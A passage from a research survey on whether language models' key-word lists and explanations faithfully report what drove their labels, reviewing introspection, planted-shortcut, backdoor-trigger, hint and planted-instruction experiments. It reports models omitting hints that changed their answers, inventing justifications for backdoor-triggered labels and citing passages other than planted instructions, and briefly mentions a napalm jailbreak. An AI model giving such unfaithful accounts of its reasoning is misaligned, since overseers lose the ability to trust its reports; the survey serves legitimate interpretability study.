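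If the label does change, the list influenced it, but the list may still misdescribe how the review influenced the label. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "tedious", and the model would call it negative if asked only for the label. Asked to list the words first, the model happens to start with "wonderful" and then labels the review "positive". "Wonderful" did affect the label, but partly because the model had just repeated it. A removal test of this prompt has to mask the word in the review and let the model write a new list, because asking for the label alone would test a different process. The model may also have settled on a label while reading the review and then chosen words to suit it, in which case listing the words before the label makes little difference.

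### Comparing the model with an outside observer

A test for privileged access compares a model's list with an outsider's. Model A classifies a review and names three words. Model B sees the review and A's label, and names the three words that it thinks influenced A. The researcher masks each list in turn and has A classify the result:

self-advantage = flip rate for A's words − flip rate for B's words

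If the advantage is zero, A's list is no better than one an outsider could have supplied. If it is positive, A may have privileged access to its own computation, or it may just be better at picking out important words. Repeating the test with A predicting B's words helps to rule out the second explanation, because a model that is simply better at the task should outperform the other on both sets of words.

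Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran an experiment of this form on a different question. They asked models to predict, without written reasoning, a property of their own reply to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character or whether the number they gave would be even. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On tasks outside the training data, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

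More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no examples of predicting its new behaviour. Its predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This is good evidence that a model can predict itself better than another model trained on thousands of examples of its behaviour can.

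This is weaker evidence about key-word lists. Before the fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and an ordinary user asking for key words has not fine-tuned the model to describe itself. The advantage also disappeared on the question closest to a word list, whether something in the conversation would influence the answer. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time.

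Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by internally simulating its reply and then working out a property of that reply. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. To find influential words by simulation, a model would have to simulate its label for several altered versions of the text and compare the results while producing one short list. This seems considerably harder than working out the second character of a reply.

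### Whether similarity explains the advantage

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two models may differ in their training and general tendencies as well as in their access to A's internal states. A model may predict itself better than another model can simply because it resembles itself more. A fair test needs to compare A with a model that is almost identical to it.

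They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. For pairs of sentences that differ in whether they are grammatical, they measured each model's preference from the probabilities it assigned:

Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues then asked the model which sentence was better English and compared its answers with these preferences. If a model had privileged access to itself, its answers should have matched its own preferences better than they matched a near-copy's. More similar models predicted each other better, but there was no extra benefit when a model predicted itself. The models were not fine-tuned for the task, which makes the test closer to how people ask for key words.

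The same study found that the models were accurate both when the researchers compared probabilities and when they asked the models directly, but the two sets of answers agreed only weakly (kappa of about 0.25). The models therefore seem to use partly different knowledge when they judge a sentence and when they assign it a probability. The same could be true of classifying a review and saying which of its words matter, though judging grammar is a rather different task.

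Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts part of this objection. It interprets the results as showing that models predict themselves better because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but not that they are aware of how they process information. This resembles the case of the director's name, where the list is right because it comes from the same weights. A user who wants a useful list may not care whether the advantage comes from similarity, but this matters when someone claims that the list reports the computation.

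Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Under this definition, occlusion could identify the influential words better than the model does without disproving introspection, because it needs many more calls to the model. The right comparison is with another model that reads the review once.

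Their own experiment asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature setting was high or low. The models almost always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. They were apparently looking for clues in the text, much as a model might look for words in a review that sound decisive. But temperature changes how a program samples from the model's probabilities and may leave few traces in the activations, whereas the cause of a label has to pass through them. Models that can't report their temperature might therefore still be able to report which words drove a label.

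Other studies are more favourable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests models on their own arbitrary preferences, which general knowledge should not reveal, and claims causal evidence for an introspection mechanism that involves attention. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a self-advantage in predicting how the answer changes when part of the input is missing, a task much closer to listing key words, but only after models are trained for it. A review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed, which seems fair. The positive results closest to key-word lists mostly come from models trained to describe themselves.

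### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's description of its method with the method they find in its activations. For example, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add in some other way.

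This shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation can come from separate processes. It has limited bearing on key-word lists, because a list identifies inputs but not the steps used to process them. If the model had instead named 36 and 59 as the inputs that determined its answer, it would have been right. A key-word list can therefore be correct even when an explanation of the steps is wrong.

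Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments that seemed to show models reporting their own activations. In one, researchers sorted texts into two groups by the activations they produced in Llama 3.1 8B, then gave the model examples and asked it to sort new texts. The model succeeded, but it could have done so by learning to recognise properties of the text that the groups reflected. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the input words before any layer has processed them, and these classifiers did as well as the model or better.

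They also grouped texts by their activations in a way that no longer matched the texts' meaning. With access to the activations, the model could in principle have sorted these texts perfectly, but its accuracy dropped to about that of always choosing the larger group. Removal tests of ordinary key-word lists have the same weakness.

Singh and colleagues add that a model can use its internal states without reporting on them. A model that labels a review uses its activations to determine sentiment, but nobody takes this as evidence of introspection. For introspection, they require a representation about another representation, such as one that marks an answer as a guess. A useful key-word list may not need this. A list that reliably matches the causes of the label would help an auditor even if ordinary processing produced it, although calling it introspection would then be misleading.

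*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether Claude models notice when a researcher adds a vector representing a concept to their activations. The models sometimes did. Nothing in the text reveals the change, so noticing it depends on something internal. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported that someone had altered their activations in this condition too, so they may have detected something unusual without recognising its source.

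*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect such a change without being able to identify the concept. If so, the ability is of little use for key-word lists, because the model would still have to guess which word influenced it.

The most relevant positive result comes from a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, as described by Singh and colleagues. The study trained models to give different features randomly chosen weights in a decision, and the models reported those weights accurately, although nothing in the input revealed them. This is close to asking which words matter, and because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge. But the models may have stored a general fact about themselves during training, such as that they give price a large weight. Such a fact would help with a question about the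 classifier's general rule, but it would not show that a model can find the words behind one particular label, which may depend on how the words combine.

### What training rewards

Training also gives a reason to expect lists that sound right whether or not they are faithful. Agarwal and colleagues point out that human raters reward answers that seem coherent to them. A rater can see the review, the label and the key-word list, but not the model's activations, so two equally convincing lists get the same rating even if only one is faithful. If the real cause of the label was a header or a stray name, the faithful list will probably get a lower rating than an unfaithful list that sounds right.

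Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 refused a request for instructions to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. When the same request was placed in a story about a dead grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, the model complied. They conclude that the model had not based its refusal on "napalm". That doesn't follow, because "napalm" may have caused the refusal and the story may have outweighed it in the second prompt. Masking "napalm" in the original request would have been a better test.

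The argument about training is more convincing than the example, but it describes an incentive and does not measure its effect. Training could also make lists more faithful by making models better at describing things in general. Mayne and colleagues looked at successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, and found signs that during the later stages of training, its explanations became more useful for predicting its behaviour. If this holds for other models, rewarding plausible answers doesn't necessarily make explanations less informative.

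### Explanations that cite supporting words

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) offers some evidence that explanations follow the evidence in the text. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news articles and 70,000 short descriptions of albums, companies and other things, and explained each label in prose. Patil also trained linear classifiers, which give each word or two-word phrase a weight that anyone can inspect. For each text, Patil checked how many of the terms that counted most for and against the linear classifier's prediction appeared in R1's explanation. The table uses up to five terms of each kind and one of the two types of linear classifier tested.

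| Texts | R1's label | Supporting terms mentioned | Opposing terms mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | Correct | 52% | 12% |
| Short descriptions | Wrong | 30% | 21% |
| News articles | Correct | 53% | 15% |
| News articles | Wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews | Correct | 28% | 13% |
| Film reviews | Wrong | 21% | 20% |

In all three datasets, explanations of correct labels mentioned more supporting terms and fewer opposing ones than explanations of incorrect labels. Patil takes this as a sign that explanations are not purely made up afterwards. But the same pattern could appear if R1 justified its labels after the fact. If R1 wrongly calls a review negative and the linear classifier calls it positive, the terms that oppose the linear classifier's prediction are the negative ones. An explanation that defends R1's label will naturally cite those terms, however R1 arrived at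 it.

Patil cautions that his measures show agreement with an outside source of evidence and do not directly measure faithfulness to R1's internal decision process. His removal test supports this caution. R1's accuracy on the news articles was 84.8% after he removed the supporting terms and 85.4% after he removed random terms. About 7.3% of labels differed between the two edits, so the terms had some effect. But a term that matters to a linear classifier may matter little to R1.

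### Explanations that help predict the model

Mayne and colleagues make a stronger case for self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each case was a short description with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The model answered and explained its answer. An observer, another language model, then had to predict the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results over five observers.

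The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Explanations from every model helped, with gains from 11% to 37% (3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy), so they contained some information about behaviour. The average gain was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

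The explanations could also mislead. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A user who relied on the stated principle would have missed that gender affected the decision.

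To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. Observers did slightly better with the model's own explanation:

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
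| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences are small but statistically reliable. Some of the advantage may come from written reasoning that the outside model could not see, but Gemma 3 also had an advantage, and it does not write such reasoning. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

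In the same table, another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain that the model's own explanation did. Most of what helped the observers was therefore available to any capable model that knew the case and the answer. The objection about similarity applies to the remaining advantage, because the replacement explanations always came from a different model family and a near-copy of the model might have done just as well.

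The results also apply to prose explanations, which can say that a patient's age mattered because it was above a threshold, or that two symptoms mattered only in combination. A list of three words leaves out these details, so it would probably help an observer less. The descriptions also had a fixed set of features, so there were fewer candidates to choose from than in a film review.

Even a large gain would not show that an explanation reports the computation. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease by much the same criteria as a medical textbook and also writes its explanations from general medical knowledge. If its explanation lists age and chest pain as important, an observer could use that to predict the model's next answer correctly, but the textbook would help in the same way, and it contains nothing about the model. If the model instead relied on an irrelevant detail, such as the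 order of the symptoms, the textbook would no longer help. An explanation that still helped would be much better evidence that the model has access to the computation.

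## Tests in which the real cause is known

Experimenters can make an unexpected feature of the text decide the label, confirm that it does, and then ask the model for the key words. That way, they know the right answer before they see the model's list. The order of a patient's symptoms would be a useful feature to test, because textbooks don't give it as a reason for a diagnosis.

A removal test has no known correct answer to compare against, so redundant cues can make a good list of words look wrong. Doi and colleagues had no known correct answers for ordinary texts, so they used the word with the largest occlusion effect instead, which they call a "pseudo-ground truth".

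### Planted shortcuts in older classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted causes in text classifiers to test which attribution methods would detect them. They used BERT and an LSTM, older kinds of network that return a label and can't be asked which words mattered. But their way of establishing the cause also suits prompted models.

For the simplest shortcut, the researchers took texts from the training data, inserted the made-up word "#0" or "#1" at a random place, and set the label to 0 or 1 to match, regardless of the rest of the text. Adding these altered texts enlarged the training data by 20%. They trained one model on this mixture and another of the same design on the original data, then tested both on texts that all contained a shortcut. The first model got at least 99.7% of the labels right in every test, while the second got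 50%, which is chance. Since nothing else in the texts could reveal the label, the first model must have used the shortcut. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

Two other shortcuts needed a pair of words. In one, "#0" or "#1" counted only if another special word was also present, and in the other, the label depended on which of the two came first. The researchers scored each attribution method by precision at k:

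precision at k = (shortcut words among the k highest-scoring words) / k

Here k is the number of words in the shortcut, and the score is an average over all texts. The table gives the results for film-review sentences of about 20 tokens.

| Classifier and method | One word | Two words together | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| BERT, Input×Gradient | 29% | 58% | 31% |
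| BERT, LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| LSTM, size of the gradient | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| LSTM, Input×Gradient | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| LSTM, LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 100% | 84% | 85% |

The size of the gradient identified BERT's shortcuts almost perfectly but found only about half of each two-word shortcut in the LSTM. Input×Gradient did much better on the LSTM than on BERT, where it failed to rank the decisive word first in 71% of sentences. Fayyaz et al. and Randl et al. both compared key-word lists with Input×Gradient. The method may work better on the models they tested, which differ considerably from BERT, but a list that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

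### A planted cue for a key-word list

A prompted model can learn a shortcut from labelled examples in the prompt, without any training. Suppose the prompt contains 30 labelled film reviews that each mention a day of the week. Every review that mentions Tuesday has the label "negative", however enthusiastic it is, and the others have the labels they deserve. The test then has four steps:

1. Write 100 favourable reviews of 18 words that mention Monday, and make a copy of each that mentions Tuesday instead.
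2. Classify both versions several times. The cue decides the label if the Monday version comes out positive and the Tuesday version negative.
3. After the model has classified the Tuesday version, ask in a follow-up turn for the three most important words that led to its decision, which is close to the wording that Tan and colleagues use.
4. Count how often the list includes "Tuesday" when the cue decided the label.

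Swapping one weekday for another keeps the review's length and grammar the same, so odd-looking text is unlikely to explain a changed label. Asking for the key words in a follow-up turn keeps that request from affecting the label. If the prompt asks for the label and the words together, the experimenter should use that same prompt in step 2.

In an invented example, the cue decides 90 of the 100 labels, and the list includes "Tuesday" in 30 of those 90 cases and in none of the other ten. The rate is 30/90, or 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 43%. Dividing by all 100 texts would wrongly count the model's correct omissions in the other ten as failures.

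The 33% score should be compared with what the model could score by chance. Three words drawn at random from 18 would include "Tuesday" one time in six. But if nine of the 18 are content words and the model names three of those at random, a third of its lists will include "Tuesday". That matches the invented result, which would then be no evidence that the model can identify why it called the reviews negative.

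The ten texts in which the cue failed are also informative. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) scores explanations by the correlation between influence (whether an inserted word changes the label) and mention (whether the explanation includes it). For yes-or-no values, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a is the number of texts in which the cue had influence and the model named it, b the number with influence but no mention, c with mention but no influence, and d with neither. The invented result gives a = 30, b = 60, c = 0 and d = 10, so φ is 300/1,375, or 0.22. If the model had also named "Tuesday" in three of the ten other texts, φ would fall to 0.02, because it would be naming the word about a third of the time whether or not it mattered. Ten texts are too few to tell these cases apart, so a real test needs more texts in which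 the cue is present but has no effect.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* shows that the cue can be an ordinary inserted word, so the model doesn't need to learn a shortcut first. One sentence described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It answered "neutral" with 99.8% probability. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", it answered "entailment" with 93.8% probability. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and did not mention "greyish". *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same definitions of influence and mention and trains models to make the two match.

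This version is easy to run on a black-box model, but most inserted words don't change the label, so it takes many attempts to collect enough cases where one does. The labels that change are also those that were easy to change, and the new label may depend on the rest of the sentence as well as the inserted word. In the "greyish" example, the list should perhaps include both "greyish" and "sweeping".

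### Rules and triggers that a model has learned

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) asked models to state the rule they were following. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input is a string of five words or numbers, labelled "True" or "False". The model sees labelled examples, classifies new strings, and then either chooses the rule from two options or states it in its own words.

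A model can get the labels right by following a rule slightly different from the intended one, so the researchers also tested it on altered inputs. For a rule about the word "receive", for instance, they misspelled the word as "recieve". They accepted any rule the model stated that matched its behaviour over a wide range of inputs, even if it was not the intended rule.

| Model | Labels right | Labels right, altered inputs | Rule chosen from two | Rule stated in own words |
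|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3 model, 13 billion parameters) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

These scores cover only the three kinds of rule that each model classified best, so the models were not all explaining the same rules. Even so, GPT-3 followed its rules almost as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever state them. Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it followed ten kinds of rule with over 90% accuracy on both ordinary and altered inputs. It stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations of the other rules, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one.

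The labelled examples were in the prompt when the model had to state the rule. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person could work out every rule from 16 examples, so GPT-4 could have done the same without any information about how it had made its own classifications. They therefore call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. GPT-3's failure is also ambiguous, because it may have been bad at describing patterns. Sherburn and colleagues finished most of the work by June 2023, and models have since become much better at this kind of puzzle.

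Stating a rule is also harder than listing words. If the rule is "contains the word 'lizard'", a model that named "lizard" would pass a key-word test even if it couldn't say whether the word's position mattered. But if the rule is "does not contain the word 'pig'", a string is labeled "True" because "pig" is absent, so a list of words from the text can't include the word that matters.

The closest test on an ordinary text classifier comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on film reviews so that one added word would determine the sentiment label. The trigger worked on 95% of reviews, and the model was 97% accurate on reviews without it. They then had the model complete a sentence of the form "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because".

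The model named the trigger word as the cause in about 17% of cases with a trigger. In one case, the trigger "##" changed the label of a review that called a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" from negative to positive. When asked repeatedly to explain the new label, the model wrote once that the film was "impactful and thought-provoking", once that "unflinchingly" had a positive connotation, and once that "##" had a "neutral or positive connotation". The last explanation is nonsense as a sentence, but a key-word list that included "##" would have been right. Lists might identify the trigger more than 17% of the time because they don't require the model to justify an absurd cause.

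Ge and colleagues also examined the model's attention while it wrote these explanations. When a review contained a trigger, the model attended more to the words it had just written and less to the review than it did for clean reviews. This fits a model making up support for a label it has already received, although attention weights alone can't show what the explanation was based on.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

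Critics of self-explanation more often cite experiments on written reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. Models followed these cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They inserted six kinds of hint into questions from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, when a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

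In this kind of test, the model answers each question with and without the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, examine cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer only when given the hint. Another language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Models switched answers 1% to 5% of the time for no apparent reason, so Chua and Evans used hints that caused more switches, typically 10% to 30%.

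DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time when it was the opinion of a Stanford professor, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 25% when the cue was a black square that marked the correct option in the worked examples and a possibly wrong one in the real question. No model did well when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?". Of these cues, the black square is the most similar to a planted word, because it is a small mark in the input that has no meaning apart from the pattern in the examples.

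Young tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions, using the six kinds of hint from Chen and colleagues. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of active parameters explained very little of the variation between models.

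| What the hint was | Share of switches with an acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag beside the question contains the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

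DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed. The choice of judge certainly matters. The rate for the professor's hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3% under a second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to other models. The rates from these studies are therefore too uncertain to measure a model's honesty. Key-word lists avoid much of this difficulty, because a program can check whether "Tuesday" is in the list.

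Young also searched the hidden reasoning and the visible answer separately for words associated with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but the prompt only told them to select one answer. It did not ask what influenced their choice, so leaving the hint out of a short answer is not the same as concealing it when asked.

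The same difference limits what we can learn from these studies about key-word lists. The model wrote its reasoning to solve a problem and was not told to report every influence, whereas a model asked for key words is asked directly for influences. A hint such as a professor's opinion is also a whole statement with an obvious social meaning, and it comes from outside the text to be classified. These results are a good reason not to assume that written reasoning covers every cause, but we can't use them to estimate how often a key-word list would omit one.

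### Asking about the cause directly

No published experiment seems to have planted a cue in texts for classification and then asked the model for the top k words. *TracLLM* (2025) comes closest, but it uses passages instead of words. It tests ways of finding the part of a long document that led a model to a wrong answer. The researchers took documents averaging more than 10,000 words and hid, at five random places in each, an instruction to give that wrong answer. They split each document into 100-word passages and had Llama 3.1 8B cite the passages that supported its answer.

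On one set of documents, only 22% of the five passages that Llama cited contained the planted instruction, though a random choice would have scored about 6%. Removing one passage at a time did worse, at 17%, because four copies of the instruction still remained each time. When the model received each passage by itself, 94% of the top five contained the instruction. This is the problem of redundant cues again, and here we know that the low occlusion scores are wrong.

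The prompt may have contributed to Llama's poor result. It asked which passages support the answer, and an instruction to output "Tim Cook" doesn't support that answer. When the planted passages contained false information instead, Llama's share of correct citations rose to between 61% and 74%. GPT-4o, explaining Llama's answers rather than its own, did better than Llama in every comparison, with 63% to 83% for planted instructions and 77% to 88% for false information. Evidently, a more capable model can find the cause of another model's answer more often than that model can. But adding "Do not cite this passage" to the false passages lowered GPT-4o's share of correct citations to between 37% and 55%, so whoever writes a text could influence the explanation as well as the label.

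In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason for leaving something out into models' hidden reasoning. When asking for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, they inserted the idea of avoiding Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The insertion reduced the rate at which models included the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the models to explain the omission, with questions such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

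| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed an extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Training a model to be polite discourages it from repeating that, so the plausible reasons are a fairer comparison with key words. Even with plausible reasons, two of the three models usually gave some other explanation. A direct question therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, although the cause here was in the model's own reasoning rather than in text the user had provided. Hao and colleagues also describe asking the question after all 30,000 altered replies, which would include those that still mentioned the expected item. If so, some of the disclosure rates are too low, particularly for DeepSeek-R1.

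Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, looked for real causes instead of planting them. They removed one word at a time from a partly written chain of reasoning and recorded when the most probable next word changed. For each word whose removal changed it, they marked the word and asked the same model whether deleting it would change the next word. The right answer was always yes, but the models answered no in 10.7% to 79.7% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

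Some of these causes were very slight. In the paper's example, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which let "significant", at 12.1%, overtake it. A model could easily fail to report an effect that small. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 and human annotators mostly agreed with the models' yes-or-no answers, and in a sample of the words whose influence the models had denied, people rated 87% as superfluous to the reasoning. The models thus seem to have judged which words ought to matter, as any reader could. Jiang and colleagues did not test classification, and they asked yes-or-no questions about one marked word rather than requesting a list. But the result is what we would expect if a model infers its key words from the text.

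### How far the result carries over

A model might name a planted cue only because it stands out, as a stray "##" at the end of a review does. Experimenters can check for this by giving the review and the label to a copy of the model that never learned the trigger. If the copy names "##" just as often, the original model's list of words is no evidence that it knew what caused its label. When the cue is in the prompt's labelled examples, any capable reader of the whole prompt can find it, so the test can show that the list is useful but not that the model has privileged access to its own computation.

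Other cues may be unusually hard to report. People rarely call a film bad because its review mentions Tuesday, so a model trained on ordinary explanations may name a more sensible word even if it could identify the real cause. Planting the cue by fine-tuning can also make a model worse at answering questions, as may have happened to GPT-3, so a low score might reflect the fine-tuning more than the model that people actually use.

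A model that reliably names a planted cue such as "Tuesday" may still be bad at judging whether "boring", "dull" or "overlong" influenced its label most. A planted cue is meant to decide the label by itself, whereas a typical review contains several words that share the influence, some of which matter only in combination. Testing several kinds of cue would help, including word pairs like those Bastings and colleagues used, because several attribution methods that found a single word did much worse on pairs.

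*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no hints added, so poor results can't be dismissed as a product of artificial cues. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Such contradictions suggest that something other than the stated reasoning produced the answer, but they don't reveal what, so an experimenter would still have nothing to check a list of key words against.

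## How to get a more faithful list

If a model omits planted cues from its list, or names words that didn't affect its classification, the user can try to improve the list. Some remedies need only a few more calls to the model, while others need thousands of training examples. The simplest is to repeat the question.

### Asking several times

At a temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different lists. Tan and colleagues suggest running the procedure n times, counting how often each word appears among the top k, and dividing the counts by n. This gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, which a program can display as a heatmap. They propose this for their counterfactual methods, described below, and give no results. The procedure works just as well with a plain request.

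Suppose that, across ten requests for three words from a negative review, a model names "boring" ten times, "slow" seven times, "ending" five times, and other words eight times in total. Dividing each count by ten gives "boring", "slow" and "ending" weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.5. The weights of all the words add up to 3 because each run contributes three words. The 0.7 estimates how likely the model is to name "slow" when asked. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so ten runs are too few to establish that "slow" ranks above "ending".

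A weight of 0.7 for "slow" reflects how consistently the model lists the word, not how much the word contributed to the label. A model that always infers its list from the review, without any information about its own computation, will name the obvious words every time and give them weights close to 1, even if its labels actually depend on the weekday in the review. Correct answers can also vary, because a model asked for one word may reasonably alternate between "boring" and "dull" when either would produce the label alone.

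Repetition reduces the influence of accidents, such as a third word that the model chose almost at random. If most words get low weights, the user also learns not to rely on any single list. All the runs have to explain the same label, so a program should discard replies that give a different one. At the prices assumed earlier, ten runs on 10,000 short sentences cost about $13. Occlusion costs $17 for the same sentences and measures each word's effect on the label, so repetition makes more sense for long texts, where occlusion needs many more calls.

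### Showing the model a counterfactual

A counterfactual gives the model some evidence about its own behaviour before it chooses the words. Tan and colleagues give the example "This item is neither affordable, nor of good quality", which becomes positive when "both" and "and" replace "neither" and "nor". They tested two ways of using such edits. The parallel procedure has four steps:

1. The model classifies the original review.
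2. It edits the review as little as possible to reverse the label.
3. It classifies the edited review.
4. If the label changed, the model sees both versions and names the k words in the original that led to its decision. If not, the program uses direct prompting instead.

The sequential procedure starts with direct prompting, so the model first gives a label and a list of words. The model then edits the review and classifies the edited version, as before. If the label changed, the model gets both versions and its first list, which it can revise or keep. Either procedure takes four calls, while direct prompting takes one.

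The table gives the decision-changing rates after the model refilled the masked words.

| Model, texts and number of words | Direct | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Amazon, 1 / 2 / 3 | 69 / 87 / 93% | 69 / 88 / 93% | 68 / 87 / 93% |
| GPT-4o, SST2, 1 / 2 / 3 | 62 / 77 / 81% | 69 / 82 / 83% | 65 / 84 / 85% |
| GPT-4o, IMDB, 3 / 5 | 44 / 68% | 46 / 70% | 46 / 69% |
| Llama 3 70B, Amazon, 1 / 2 / 3 | 82 / 90 / 96% | 82 / 92 / 96% | 74 / 88 / 93% |
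| Llama 3 70B, SST2, 1 / 2 / 3 | 70 / 82 / 91% | 71 / 90 / 91% | 71 / 84 / 92% |
| Llama 3 70B, IMDB, 3 / 5 | 65 / 72% | 70 / 75% | 71 / 80% |

SST2 is the set of film-review sentences, and IMDB is the set of full film reviews. The parallel procedure beat direct prompting in 11 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other five, with an average gain of 2.4 percentage points. Tan and colleagues recommend it because of these results. The sequential procedure gained 1.3 points on average, but it lost 8 points with Llama on Amazon reviews when k was 1.

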